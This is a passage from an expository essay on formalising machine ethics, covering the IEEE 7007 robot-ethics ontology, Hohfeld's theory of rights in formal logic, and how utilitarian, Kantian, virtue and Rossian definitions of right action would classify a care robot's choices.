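Adding times to the records avoids the contradiction, because the statements that Hilltop was unsafe at nine and safe at noon can both stay on file. The rule must then use the latest report, so the engineers must either state that the list of reports is complete up to the present or let other software choose the latest one.

These are manageable engineering problems, and rescue services already have to deal with out-of-date reports. But two robots that use the same terms and the same prohibition could still give opposite advice about Hilltop, because one company's planner allows unchecked destinations and the other's does not.

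### When norms conflict

The two norms in the example don't conflict, because one is about where to send emergency services and the other is about where to take residents. Suppose the rescue service adds a third norm that makes it obligatory to evacuate any area at high risk of flooding. If every place that people in Wobegon can reach is unsafe, the team will break a norm whether or not it evacuates them.

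The standard has a class for this, Ethical Dilemma, which covers cases where two or more norms for an action conflict or where no option is unambiguously acceptable. Putting Wobegon in this class lets the robot alert the commander instead of following whichever norm its software checks first. After the flood, investigators can search for every dilemma the robot met and examine how the team dealt with it.

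The class labels the conflict without resolving it. Houghtaling and colleagues expect systems built on the standard to answer what dilemmas a system faces "and how to address them", but the class alone does not answer the second part. The rescue service might rank its norms, or tell the robot to choose the option likely to save the most lives, but either policy would be an addition to the standard. Even applying the label may require moral judgement. A program might detect that two norms require incompatible actions, but somebody has to judge whether an option is unambiguously acceptable, and people with different moral views will find different options acceptable.

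Engineers can also accidentally turn a moral conflict into a logical contradiction. If the new obligation marks the evacuation as "required", the prohibition marks it as "disabled", and an axiom states that no action is both, the reasoner will report a contradiction, even though the records may accurately describe a terrible situation. Engineers can avoid this by attaching each demand to the norm that makes it, because it can be true both that one norm requires the evacuation and that another forbids it.

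### Can a robot be responsible?

The claim that the standard prescribes no ethical theory is mostly right for its ontology of norms. Its ontology of violations is less neutral, because the axioms determine in advance whether a machine can be responsible for what it does.

According to Prestes and colleagues, an autonomous system that acts alone cannot be held responsible for any violation. No autonomous system can be held responsible for breaking a legal norm, even if it acted with others. A system can share responsibility for certain ethical violations, but only if it belongs to a team under human direction and its own action caused the violation. The flood robot could therefore share responsibility for advice that led to an unethical evacuation, but a care robot working by itself could not be held responsible for a late tablet.

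In the notation used above, the restriction on systems that act alone amounts to this:

∀r ∀v (AutonomousSystem(r) ∧ NormViolation(v) ∧ actsAlone(r, v) → ¬∃p ascribesResponsibility(p, r, v))

That is, if an autonomous system commits a violation while acting alone, there is nobody who ascribes responsibility for it to that system.

Houghtaling and colleagues give both legal and moral reasons. Autonomous systems are not legal persons. They can't sue or be sued, and a court can't punish them. Companies are not human either, but they can act in law because humans work in them and represent them, which is not true of a robot operating on its own. The moral argument is that such a system can't tell right from wrong, that nobody can wrong or harm it, and that no sanction would affect it. Houghtaling and colleagues add that because humans design, build and deploy these systems, a wrong can always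 be attributed to existing people or companies.

The legal argument rests on current law, which legislatures can change. A legislature could create a legal status for robots and require each robot to have a human representative and a fund for paying damages. The comparison with companies explains why robots lack this status now, but doesn't show that they could never have it. The working group seems to have expected some variation, since the ontology lets levels of responsibility for autonomous systems vary with how well developed a government's oversight of technology is. The bar on systems acting alone still applies at every level.

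The moral argument is more persuasive for the machines in these examples. Blaming a care robot for a jammed part makes no more sense than blaming a lift. But the argument depends on what a system can do, while the axiom covers every autonomous system. If someone built a robot that could tell right from wrong, the axiom would still cover it even though the argument no longer applied. The claim that there is always a human to hold responsible is also doubtful. Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care, and nobody may have been able to foresee the failure. Humans would still be among its causes, but blaming any of them might be wrong despite the axiom.

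Some researchers think that designers, operators, regulators and autonomous agents all share responsibility for outcomes. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* reports this view in a survey of related work but doesn't defend it. The IEEE axioms are compatible with part of the view, since they allow a robot in a human-directed team to share responsibility for some ethical violations. They conflict with it over legal norms and over robots that act alone.

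A more serious objection, which holds whether or not machines can be responsible, is that the standard's vocabulary isn't neutral on the question. People on both sides ought to be able to express their views in it, but anyone who ascribes responsibility to a robot that acted alone contradicts the axioms. Because the axioms make one answer to a moral question part of the meaning of the terms, a person who gives the other answer appears to have misused a word.

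The restriction also makes some real events hard to record, because people can ascribe responsibility wrongly. A hospital board might declare a robot solely responsible for a death to protect its staff. An inspector who entered this decision as an ascription would contradict the ontology, even though the board did make it. Court records must be able to include wrongful convictions, and records of robot accidents should likewise be able to include misplaced blame. The standard already has a separate class for the justification of an ascription, so the group could have allowed anyone to ascribe responsibility to a robot and ruled only that no such ascription is justified. This would still take a side, but it would let people record what happened.

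The best defence of the axiom is that it stops manufacturers, who have an interest in blaming their products, from doing so in any system that follows the standard. This is a good reason for a hospital or a government to adopt the axiom, but it is a moral and political reason, and it doesn't make the vocabulary neutral.

The group could have kept this protection and still made the core ontology more neutral by putting the restriction in the ontologies of particular applications. Users can add axioms to a shared ontology but can't cancel the ones already in it, so those who reject the restriction have to depart from the standard. If the core left the question open, any country or hospital that wanted the restriction could add it. Gruber's advice to make as few claims as the exchange of knowledge requires favours this approach. The drawback is that two systems could follow the same standard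 and disagree about whether a robot was to blame.

### Use and testing since 2021

Houghtaling and colleagues call the standard an initial step and expect better validation as developers build and deploy applications that use it. Their flood example shows that engineers can write two norms as rules and connect them to the standard's terms. The example is only a design, and the article reports no test of its advice by a rescue team.

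*Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, Santos dos Reis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, based on the standard, for the enclosed areas where factory robots work. Prestes, who chaired the working group, co-wrote the paper. The system is therefore evidence that people who know the standard well can build something with it, but weaker evidence that engineers outside the group could.

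Prestes and Houghtaling (2025) report in *Beyond Industry* that people have promoted and cited the standard outside the settings where technical standards are common. The 2024 article by Houghtaling and colleagues had 25 academic citations by March 2026. Citations show that researchers and officials have noticed the standard, but not that robots which use it behave better, or even that their makers understand its terms in the same way.

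IEEE still lists the 2021 version as active. The same working group is developing a related standard, P7007.1, for classifying the risks of AI systems, including software that doesn't control a robot. All its definitions have to comply with those of the 2021 standard, so unless the group revises the earlier axioms, the restriction on machine responsibility will apply to a much wider range of systems. In September 2025 IEEE authorised a revision of the 2015 robotics ontology that IEEE 7007 extends, so the group may have to adjust some of the terms in IEEE 7007 to match.

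Houghtaling and colleagues hope the standard will help certify robots. A certifier could check that a robot's records satisfy the axioms, but a robot with bad norms could pass that check. They accept that a robot would also have to demonstrate the expected ethical behaviour and be tested for safety and security.

It would be simpler to test whether the standard achieves its more modest aim of precise communication. Researchers could give the same twenty incidents to two companies that had never worked together, then compare the violations and grounds for responsibility that their systems recorded. If the records differed because the companies had understood a term differently, the working group could improve its axioms and explanations. The standard would still be working as intended if the differences arose because the companies had chosen different norms.

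## Rights as formal relations

In the IEEE ontology, an agent's role carries rights and obligations, so engineers who use that vocabulary need to know what a right is. The most influential analysis comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for four legal positions: claims, privileges, powers and immunities. Hohfeld thought it nearly useless to define each position on its own, so he explained them through their relations to one another. Axioms define terms in much the same way, and several researchers have turned his scheme into formal logic.

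### The four positions

Suppose Mary agrees to paint John's house. John now has a claim against Mary that she paint it, and Mary owes John a duty to paint it. These are two descriptions of one relation. If Duty(y, x, A) means that y owes x a duty to do A, then

Claim(x, y, A) ↔ Duty(y, x, A)

In words, x has a claim against y that y do A exactly when y owes x a duty to do A.

A privilege, which many writers call a liberty, is the absence of a duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a person who finds a shell on a beach has a right to pick it up, because she has no duty to leave it there. As a relation between two people:

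Privilege(x, y, A) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-A)

An agent x has a privilege against y to do A exactly when x owes y no duty not to do A. If Mary has a duty to John to paint his house, and no duty to him to refrain, she has a privilege against him to paint it but no privilege not to paint it. In *The Nature of Rights*, Wenar (2005) uses the term "paired privilege" for a privilege to do something combined with a privilege not to do it. A chess player who can capture a pawn en passant has a paired privilege, since she may take the pawn or leave it.

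Powers and immunities concern changes to these positions. John has a power to release Mary from her duty, and by using it he would end his own claim. Mary's brother has no such power, so John has an immunity against him:

Immunity(x, y, c) ↔ ¬Power(y, x, c)

Here c is a change in x's position, such as the loss of a claim.

Each position has a correlative, which the other party holds, and an opposite, which x holds if x lacks the position.

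| x's position against y | Correlative (y's position) | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | No-claim |
| Privilege | No-claim | Duty |
| Power | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability |

A liability in this sense is exposure to somebody's power and does not imply debt or fault. A privilege to do something is the opposite of a duty not to do it, so anyone without a privilege to enter a field has a duty to stay out of it.

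*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) defines rights so that any two parties have either a claim and a duty between them or a no-claim and a privilege, since one party either owes the other the duty or doesn't. But a reasoner that makes the open-world assumption can't conclude that someone has a privilege just because nobody has recorded a duty. Many legal systems let people do whatever no law forbids, and engineers who want a program to reason that way have to add that rule.

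Writing the scheme in logic also exposes ambiguities. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use one operator for "ought" and another for "sees to it that". They point out that a researcher's privilege to publish her paper could mean either that she has no duty to see to it that the paper stays unpublished, or that she has no duty to refrain from publishing it. If she has promised not to publish it but has no duty to stop her co-author from doing so, the first reading wrongly implies that she still has the privilege to publish.

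Powers are harder to formalise. Rong and Ding suggest that a person a has a power to bring about φ if

◇[a]Xφ

which means that it is possible for a to see to it that φ is true at the next moment. If somebody has offered to sell a phone, for example, the buyer can accept and so make it true that she owes the seller the price and the seller owes her the phone. Rong and Ding acknowledge that "possible" here means physically possible, which is not the same as having legal power. A paralysed man who can't speak or sign may still have the legal power to sell his house. They therefore offer a second formula for the legal effect that an action would have, whether or not the person can perform it.

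Hohfeld's own definition of a power, as an ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act, is too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, people who move house acquire duties not to disturb their new neighbours, but moving house is not the exercise of a legal power. Requiring the person to intend the legal change doesn't help, because some homeless people commit crimes to go to prison, while other people make contracts without meaning to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a better test. An act exercises a legal power only if the law gives the act its legal effect because people can be expected to do such a thing only to bring about that effect, as when they sign a contract. A program that applied Raz's test would need to represent the law's reasons as well as its rules.

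### Why a right needs two parties

A class of permitted actions is simpler than a set of relations, but it does not record to whom a duty is owed. Suppose John keeps a diary and promises only Mary, who appears in it, that he will never publish it. If the ontology has only the class, the designer must either include publishing the diary or leave it out, and neither choice records John's position. Relations can record that John has no privilege against Mary to publish but has one against everybody else. If he publishes, he wrongs Mary in particular. She can demand an apology, and she could have released him from the promise beforehand.

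Some rights hold against everybody. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, follow Hohfeld in treating such a right as a series of relations, one between the holder and each other person. John's claim that people keep off his land becomes:

∀y (Person(y) ∧ y ≠ John → Claim(John, y, stayOff))

When John invites Mary to dinner, he waives his claim that she stay out of his house, but everyone else still has a duty to stay out. Engineers have to write an exception for guests into the axiom that defines this duty, or the invitation will cause a contradiction.

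Engineers who use OWL DL can treat each claim as an individual, as they do with consents, and link it to its holder, the other party and the action. The ontology then has a class of claims, but a program can infer very little from membership in that class until it follows the links.

Leaving out one of the parties can change the meaning of a right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) formalises an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Under its definition, a person has a right to something if and only if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with her having it. The formula does not specify to whom people owe this obligation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system in which people have duties to treat one another justly but don't owe those duties to the individuals who benefit. He thought people there would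 have no rights because they could not demand just treatment as their due. Under the 2019 definition, they would have rights whenever the law forbade interference. A program proved the theory's axioms consistent by finding a model in which they are all true, but the model contains only one individual, so it hardly tests how the definition handles relations between people.

Naming both parties also lets a program represent conflicting duties. If John has signed a contract to publish his diary, he owes the publisher a duty to publish it and owes Mary a duty not to. These duties don't contradict each other because he owes them to different people. But Markovich and colleagues assume that nobody owes the same person both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. This assumption is convenient but substantial, since someone can carelessly make incompatible promises to one friend.

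None of this determines what John should do about the diary. Rong and Ding leave open how to combine duties to different people into a single all-things-considered duty, so their formulas name only the person who has the duty.

### A creditor and a speaker

Most familiar rights are combinations of Hohfeld's positions. Suppose Ann lends Ben £100. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, her right as a creditor contains:

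- a claim that Ben repay the money;
- privileges to collect the debt or not to collect it;
- a power to forgive the debt, which would end Ben's duty;
- an immunity against other private individuals cancelling it, so Carla can't forgive the debt for her.

A person can lose one of these parts and keep another. If Ann promises Carla never to collect the debt, she loses her privilege against Carla to collect it but keeps her claim against Ben.

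The right to free speech includes privileges to express an opinion or keep quiet, and claims against censorship. It also includes an immunity, because the legislature has no power to abolish these privileges and claims. Wenar applies this analysis to an author who complains that a bookshop violated his free expression by refusing to stock his book. The author is asserting an additional claim to other people's help in spreading his views. He may have an argument for it, but he can't derive it from his privilege to speak.

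Markovich and colleagues treat rival accounts of privacy in the same way. On one account, people have a right to control who has access to information about them. But a patient who needs help washing can't keep her carer from knowing about her body. For such cases, Markovich and colleagues write formulas for two other rights. One lets the patient forbid the carer to give anyone else access to the information, and the other lets her forbid the carer to mention it to her. The two formulas look almost alike, but a carer could respect one right and violate the other.

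Their logic doesn't yet represent context, which is central to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. In their example, someone may be happy to disclose his HIV status on a dating app but not to an employer. The formulas therefore represent some accounts of privacy better than others and can't show which account is correct.

### A right to do wrong

People sometimes say that a person has a right to do something wrong. For example, it may be wrong to join a bigoted club and also wrong for anyone to stop somebody from joining. In Hohfeld's terms, a right to do wrong is a claim without a privilege. The idea sounds contradictory if having a right to do something means that doing it is permissible.

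Let A be Ben's joining the club and N be not interfering with his joining. Suppose Ann owes Ben a duty not to interfere, and Ben owes Carla, whom the club's members despise, a duty not to join.

1. Duty(Ann, Ben, N). This is the first assumption.
2. Claim(Ben, Ann, N). This follows from line 1 and the definition of a claim.
3. Duty(Ben, Carla, not-A). This is the second assumption.
4. ¬Privilege(Ben, Carla, A). This follows from line 3 and the definition of a privilege.

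Lines 2 and 4 are consistent. In a world where these two duties are the only ones anybody has, both assumptions are true, and "claim" and "privilege" can have their defined meanings, so all four lines are true together. Because the rules of first-order logic are sound, no contradiction can follow from them. Ann's duty is about what she does to Ben, while Ben's is about what he does himself. The lines are still consistent if Ben owes his duty to Ann instead. If he promised her that he wouldn't join, she may reproach him, but she may not lock him in his room.

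The ontology would contain a contradiction if it also had an axiom that anyone with a claim against interference with an act has a privilege to do that act. Hohfeld's definitions don't imply that axiom, and people who believe in rights to do wrong will reject it.

Course notes from Pomona College separate two claims in the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's 1981 defence of a right to do wrong. The weaker is that such a right can exist, and the stronger is that it must, given the nature of rights. The derivation supports only the weaker claim. Defenders of moral rights to do wrong argue that personal autonomy includes making some important choices badly, while other philosophers deny that morality contains any such rights. Even the defenders don't think people have a claim against being stopped from committing wrongs such as murder. The patient who refuses her medicine may have a right of this kind.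 Perhaps she owes it to her children to look after her health, but a robot that forced the pill on her could still wrong her.

### Bare liberties, thieves and heirs

Two walkers on a beach see the same shell. Each has a privilege against the other to pick it up, but neither has a claim that the other leave it alone, so the faster walker can take it without violating any duty. Critics of Hohfeld doubt that a privilege alone is a right, since it doesn't protect its holder from interference. The usual reply is that other laws protect most privileges indirectly. For example, either walker may outrun the other to the shell, but neither may push the other over to get it.

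Wenar thinks that only some bare privileges are rights. A sheriff chasing a suspect has a right to break down a door because he is exempt from a duty that binds other people. Everybody has a privilege not to assault passers-by, but it would be odd to call this a right, because there is no general duty to assault people for anyone to be exempt from.

The thief's case is similar. Under a rule called market overt, a thief who sold stolen goods in an open market could make the buyer their legal owner. The thief therefore had a power in Hohfeld's sense, but few people would say he had a right to sell the goods. Hohfeld's scheme describes this accurately as a power without a privilege to use it. Both cases count against Hohfeld's assumption that any one of the four positions is a right by itself, but not against his accounts of privileges and powers. An ontology can avoid the problem by not classifying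 every privilege and power as a right.

The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick described a case that poses a problem for Hohfeld's definition of a claim. In it, a law gives a dead person's surviving children a right to a share of the estate. If Ben dies, his daughter Dora has this right at once. But the duty to give her the share belongs to the executor, so nobody has that duty until a court appoints an executor. Under Hohfeld's definition, Dora has no claim against anyone before the appointment.

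Wenar analyses a right to inherit as a claim that the executor pass on the estate, which works well once there is an executor. An engineer might try to cover the earlier period with a conditional:

∀y (Executor(y) → Duty(y, Dora, payShare))

The formula is true while Ben's estate has no executor, but for the wrong reason. In classical logic, any statement about all executors is true if there are none, so the formula would still be true if a stranger's name replaced Dora's. To distinguish Dora from the stranger, the axiom has to specify what an executor would owe each of them if a court appointed one.

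A better reply is that Dora has other positions from the start, such as an immunity against her relatives if they have no power to give away her share. Her "right in the estate" is then an immunity now and a claim later, and every claim still has a corresponding duty. Someone who sides with MacCormick can answer that the executor will owe Dora her share because she already has a right to it. Hohfeld's definition can't express this, because "if and only if" doesn't indicate which side explains the other.

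The law also recognises some rights before anyone has worked out what duties they impose and on whom. A constitution might give every child a right to education years before a court decides whether towns or the national government must pay for it. It seems best to reserve "claim" as a technical term for a right with a correlative duty, and to accept that people also use "right" for entitlements whose duties nobody has yet assigned.

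### What rights are for

A list of somebody's positions doesn't show which of them are rights. Wenar borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a city council has no power to award you a pension. You therefore have an immunity against the council awarding you one, but nobody would call that immunity a right. Most philosophers conclude that a right must also serve some purpose for its holder, and two theories of that purpose have dominated the debate.

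According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. Hart compared the holder to "a small scale sovereign". Ann has a right to her £100 because she can either insist that Ben repay it or release him from the debt. According to the interest theory, rights protect their holders' interests. In Raz's version, a being that is capable of having rights has one if, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason to hold somebody else to a duty. Ann has a right on this theory too, because lenders have an interest in getting their money back.

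The theories disagree about infants and animals. A baby can't waive a duty or insist on it, and neither can a dog, so the will theory implies that they have no rights. Both can suffer, so the interest theory allows them rights against cruelty. The will theorist's premise is easy to write as an axiom:

∀x ∀y ∀A (Right(x, y, A) → CanWaive(x, y, A))

Given a record that a baby can't waive anything, a reasoner with this axiom will conclude that the baby has no right against abuse.

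Will theorists can say that adults have a duty not to abuse babies but don't owe that duty to the babies. Hart also suggested that parents could exercise a child's rights, though Wenar objects that this gives up the idea that the right-holder is in control. Hart saw it as a strength of his theory that it denied rights to animals, since people did not speak of animals as having them, but Wenar points out that people now often do.

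The will theory has trouble with some adults' rights as well. Nobody can legally waive their claim against enslavement, so the theory implies that it is not a right, even though a waivable claim not to have one's foot tickled with a feather counts as a right. Some will theorists reply that an official has discretion over whether to prosecute, but then the right against torture would belong to the prosecutor rather than the victim. A Kantian reply is more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extensional Adequacy of Theories of Rights* describes it as allowing unwaivable rights where a waiver would undermine the will that the right exists to protect. This may explain the right against enslavement, but it doesn't explain the rights of babies, who can't yet make choices.

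The interest theory has its own counterexamples. A judge has a right to sentence criminals, but the law doesn't give judges this power for their own benefit. Some interest theorists reply that the judge's power isn't a right, because only claims are rights. This avoids the counterexample but departs from the way most people use the word "right".

The interest theory can also grant too many rights. If Ann pays a builder to mend a friend's roof, the friend's grandmother may be glad of it, but she has no right to the repair. Interest theorists use Bentham's test to exclude such people. In Kurki's (2018) formulation, from *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, a party has a right correlative to a duty only if a breach would involve a development that is typically detrimental to that party. On a stricter version, x has a right under a rule only if nobody can break the rule without harming x. The builder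 can leave the roof unmended without harming the grandmother, who may never hear about it. A program could apply either version only if someone first defined "detrimental" or "harm".

Wenar rejects the search for a single purpose of rights. He lists six things that rights do, including protecting people and giving them discretion, and counts a position as a right if it does at least one of them. This definition covers both the baby and the judge. But *State-of-the-Art* (Frydrych 2018) argues that the new alternatives to the two theories are all versions of the interest theory. *Value Pluralism and the Two Concepts of Rights* (Spector 2009) said that the controversy had run for decades and seemed impossible to resolve.

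*Authority and Interest in the Theory of Right* (Nieswandt 2016) proposes separating what a right consists of from what justifies it. On this view, a right is a set of prohibitions, permissions and commands, and people must appeal to interests to justify it. This separation would suit an ontology well because engineers could record the rules that make up a patient's rights without first settling which interests justify them, and people who disagreed about the justification could use the same records.

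### Owing a duty to someone

Hohfeld's definitions reduce claims and privileges to one relation, owing somebody a duty. Two programs with the same complete list of who owes what to whom will derive the same claims and privileges. Immunities depend on powers in the same way. These definitions let programs avoid common mistakes, such as inferring from one person's privilege to act that others have a duty to help.

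But "owes a duty to" is a primitive relation here, and people who disagree about rights will also disagree about what it means. Everyone may agree that staff must not tie a patient with advanced dementia to her bed. An interest theorist will say that they owe this duty to her, since her well-being is the reason for it. A strict will theorist will say that they don't, since she can neither enforce the duty nor waive it. Frydrych warns against reducing the debate to the question of whom a duty is owed to, because each theory's answer depends on its prior conception of a right. If so, formalising directed duties more precisely won't end the disagreement.

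A legislature can give the patient a legal right by declaring that staff owe her the duty and that a guardian may enforce it. Programs can then apply the statute, although a will theorist may still deny that she has a moral right. Without such a law, the hospital has to choose what to record. If it follows the will theory and leaves the patient out of the relation, and a nurse then ties her to the bed, the program can report that the nurse broke a rule but not that he wronged her.

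## Right action under rival definitions

Even a complete record of who owes what to whom doesn't settle what anybody should do when duties conflict, as John's do over his diary. Moral theories try to settle this by defining right action. Their definitions often contain "if and only if", so they look ready for a reasoner to use.

### Permissible and required

Suppose a nurse has time to sit with only one of two equally lonely patients. She may sit with either, so in one sense both visits would be right. But neither visit is her duty, which is only to make one or the other. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, drew this distinction in a chapter that Crisp reprints and discusses in *The Right and the Morally Good*. If Alternative(b, a) means that the agent could do b instead of a, then

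Required(a) ↔ Permissible(a) ∧ ∀b (Alternative(b, a) → ¬Permissible(b))

An act is required if and only if it is permissible and the agent has no other permissible option. Given this axiom, a moral theory only has to define "permissible".

Published definitions of "right" don't always distinguish the two senses. In one formulation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right act must produce more net good than any other available act, so if the nurse's two visits would do equal good, neither is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts every act that ties for best as right. Two programs using these definitions would classify the nurse's visits differently, but their designers could resolve this by renaming one of the classes.

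Virtue ethicists often use "right" in a third sense, reserving it for excellent or praiseworthy acts, as Kawall (2014) explains in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*. Ross thought that a man who pays a debt only because he fears the courts does the right act but deserves no moral credit for it. An ontology needs a separate class for praiseworthy acts. Otherwise, it must either exclude this payment from the right acts or classify it as praiseworthy.

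### Three definitions

Act-utilitarians judge each act by how much welfare it produces for everyone it affects. If W(a) is the total welfare that would result from a, then

Permissible(a) ↔ ∀b (Alternative(b, a) → W(a) ≥ W(b))

Under a utilitarian definition, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would produce more welfare. To make this exact, the designer of an ontology has to define welfare, and utilitarians have argued about what happiness is since John Stuart Mill distinguished higher from lower pleasures in the nineteenth century. The designer also has to specify which acts count as alternatives, and whether to compare the welfare each act would actually produce or the welfare the agent could reasonably expect from it.

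Immanuel Kant's theory looks at the principle on which a person acts, which he called a maxim. In the formulation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), people must act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal law. If every act has exactly one maxim, this becomes:

Permissible(a) ↔ CanWillAsLaw(agent(a), maxim(a))

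Here "maxim" and "can will" both need definitions. A carer who hides a pill might be acting on the maxim "I will deceive patients when it suits me" or "I will hide medicine from patients who would otherwise come to harm", and the two maxims may get different verdicts. Kant offered a second formulation, that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. An engineer who preferred that version would have to define "merely as a means" instead.

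*Virtue Theory and Abortion* (Hursthouse, 1991) gives a virtue-ethical definition, on which an action is right exactly when a virtuous agent in the same situation would do it. A virtuous agent is someone who has and exercises the virtues, and a virtue is a character trait that a human being needs to flourish. Hursthouse intends the definition to allow for ties. One virtuous woman might take her father off life support while another, in the same circumstances, keeps hers on it, and both would act rightly. Linda Zagzebski, quoted in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action* (Swanton, 2001), distinguishes a right act, which a suitably virtuous and informed person *might* do, from a duty, which such a person *would* do.

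Critics suspect that this definition is circular. Benevolence seems to be a virtue because it leads people to do right acts such as relieving pain, so "right" helps to define "virtue" and "virtue" helps to define "right". A reasoner would accept such a pair of axioms, but it could not use them to classify any act until somebody specified which acts were right or which people were virtuous. Hursthouse answers that she defines the virtues through flourishing rather than through right action. She grants that flourishing is hard to grasp, but points out that the Kantians' concept of rationality and the utilitarians' concept of happiness are too. She leaves open whether a full account of flourishing would eventually depend on "right".

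Swanton has a different worry, about how good a virtuous agent has to be. A kind and honest person may know nothing about medicine, and even the wisest doctor can't take account of a danger nobody has discovered. Swanton instead defines an act as right if and only if it is "overall virtuous". An act is virtuous in some respect if it achieves what the virtue aims at. This definition takes account of how things turn out, but "overall" now needs a definition.

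Michael Slote offers another version, based on motives. In the passage that Kawall quotes, an act is acceptable if it comes from a good motive, or at least does not come from a bad one such as malice or indifference to humanity. If a care robot has no motives, nothing it does comes from a bad one, so everything it does counts as acceptable. Slote was writing about people, but an engineer who copied his definition into a robot's ontology would get this result.

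### Medicine in the soup

An elderly patient refuses her medicine, and the care robot can either respect her refusal or hide the medicine in her soup. Suppose that these are its only options, that total welfare will be 6 if it respects her refusal and 8 if it hides the medicine, and that these figures include every effect on everyone. The utilitarian definition leads to a verdict in four steps:

1. W(hide) = 8 and W(respect) = 6. These are the recorded facts.
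2. Permissible(hide). Its only alternative produces 6, and 8 ≥ 6.
3. ¬Permissible(respect). Its alternative produces 8, and 6 is less than 8.
4. Required(hide). Lines 2 and 3 meet the conditions for a required act.

Now suppose that the hospital replaces the utilitarian definition with an exceptionless rule against deception, and makes this the only rule:

Permissible(a) ↔ ¬Deceives(a)

1. Deceives(hide) and ¬Deceives(respect). Staff have recorded both.
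2. ¬Permissible(hide). This follows from the definition.
3. Permissible(respect). This also follows from the definition.
4. Required(respect). Lines 2 and 3 meet the conditions for a required act.

The definition is crude, since it permits any cruel act that is honest. A more cautious designer would write only that no deceptive act is permissible. The reasoner could still derive line 2, but not lines 3 and 4, because a rule against deception doesn't establish that honest acts are permissible.

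The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) summarises Kant's argument that lying is always wrong. If there were a universal law that people may lie to escape difficulties, everyone would know about it, and nobody could gain by lying. One can argue the same way about hiding medicine in the soup. If everybody knew that carers did this, patients would inspect their meals and the trick would stop working. But a patient who forgets everything within the hour would eat the soup anyway, so it isn't obvious that Kant's test forbids the trick in her case. A rule against all lying is much easier to program than the test that is supposed to justify it.

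Hursthouse's definition can't be used to decide whether an action is right until somebody adds a premise about what a virtuous agent would do in this case. Hursthouse thinks that virtues sometimes only appear to conflict, as they may seem to here, where kindness favours hiding the medicine and honesty favours leaving it out. Someone who wonders whether to conceal a painful truth, for example, may need to realise that concealing that sort of truth isn't kind. She doesn't regard the difficulty of applying her definition as a fault, because she thinks moral knowledge takes experience and a good theory should explain why. That is a fair answer to philosophers who expect too much of theories, but it gives the robot's designers nothing they can enter as a fact.

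The utilitarian verdict also becomes less clear if the figures are uncertain. Suppose that the patient may find out about the medicine, and that if she does, she will stop trusting her food and welfare will fall to 2. If the probability of this is p, the expected welfare of hiding the medicine is

8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p

which is less than 6 whenever p is more than one third. If p is one half, the expected welfare is 5, so a designer who uses expected welfare will classify hiding the medicine as impermissible. If the patient happens not to find out, a designer who uses actual welfare will classify the same act as required.

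### Two definitions under one name

Suppose one company's robots use the utilitarian definition, another's use the rule against deception, and a hospital merges the two ontologies because both have a class called Permissible. With the figures 8 and 6, the reasoner derives both that hiding the medicine is permissible and that it is not. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner's other conclusions become worthless too.

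The merged ontology would be faulty even before anyone entered the figures. If an act is permissible exactly when it produces the most welfare, and also exactly when it isn't deceptive, then the honest acts must be exactly the acts that produce the most welfare:

∀a (¬Deceives(a) ↔ ∀b (Alternative(b, a) → W(a) ≥ W(b)))

Neither company believes this. But if staff record that respecting the refusal is honest before entering any welfare figures, the reasoner will infer that respecting it is at least as good for everyone's welfare as hiding the medicine. It will have derived a claim about the patient's health from a rule about honesty, and the staff will get no warning because the records are still consistent.

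Separate class names for the two theories would remove the contradiction, but the companies would still disagree about what a robot may do.

### Duties that can be outweighed

Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians had each made morality too simple. Unlike Kant, he held that it is sometimes right to lie, for instance to a murderer who asks where your friend is. He also disagreed with the utilitarians, because he thought people often have a duty based on something in the past, whatever the consequences. For example, he thought you should keep a promise to someone even if keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else.

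Utilitarians reply that breaking promises also damages trust, so the totals would never be that close. Ross answered that we can make the other person's benefit large enough to cover that damage and leave a tiny surplus. He also imagined two men dying alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else will ever learn whether he kept it, but few people would say that this ends his duty. A utilitarian can still insist that the surplus decides the matter, but must then accept that our ordinary view of promises is mistaken.

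Ross's alternative is a list of prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for one's wrongs, returning services (gratitude), doing good, and not injuring others. A prima facie duty is a real consideration for or against an act, and it would decide the matter if no other consideration applied. Ross apologised for the name because it wrongly suggests that such a consideration is strictly a duty, or that it may be an illusion. Many philosophers now call these considerations pro tanto reasons.

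Suppose two patients need a nurse's help, and one of them once paid for her training. Gratitude gives her a reason to help that patient first. If the other patient is bleeding badly, she should go to him instead, but she still owes a debt to her benefactor. Ross observed that people who rightly break a promise still feel some compunction and think they should make it up to the other person.

This part of his view suits a reasoner very well:

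∀a (ReturnsService(a) → CountsFor(gratitude, a))

The axiom has no exceptions. Learning about the bleeding patient adds a reason against helping the benefactor, but the conclusion that gratitude counts in favour of helping still holds, so the axiom works in a monotonic logic. Ross similarly argued that an act that keeps a promise always has something in its favour, just as a triangle with two equal sides always has two equal angles, whatever else is true of it. But he denied that any general description is enough to make an act right overall, because that depends on the whole act. Particularists go further and deny that a feature such as gratitude must always count in favour of an act.

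Ross did offer a general statement about overall rightness. Of all the acts open to the agent, the right ones have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness:

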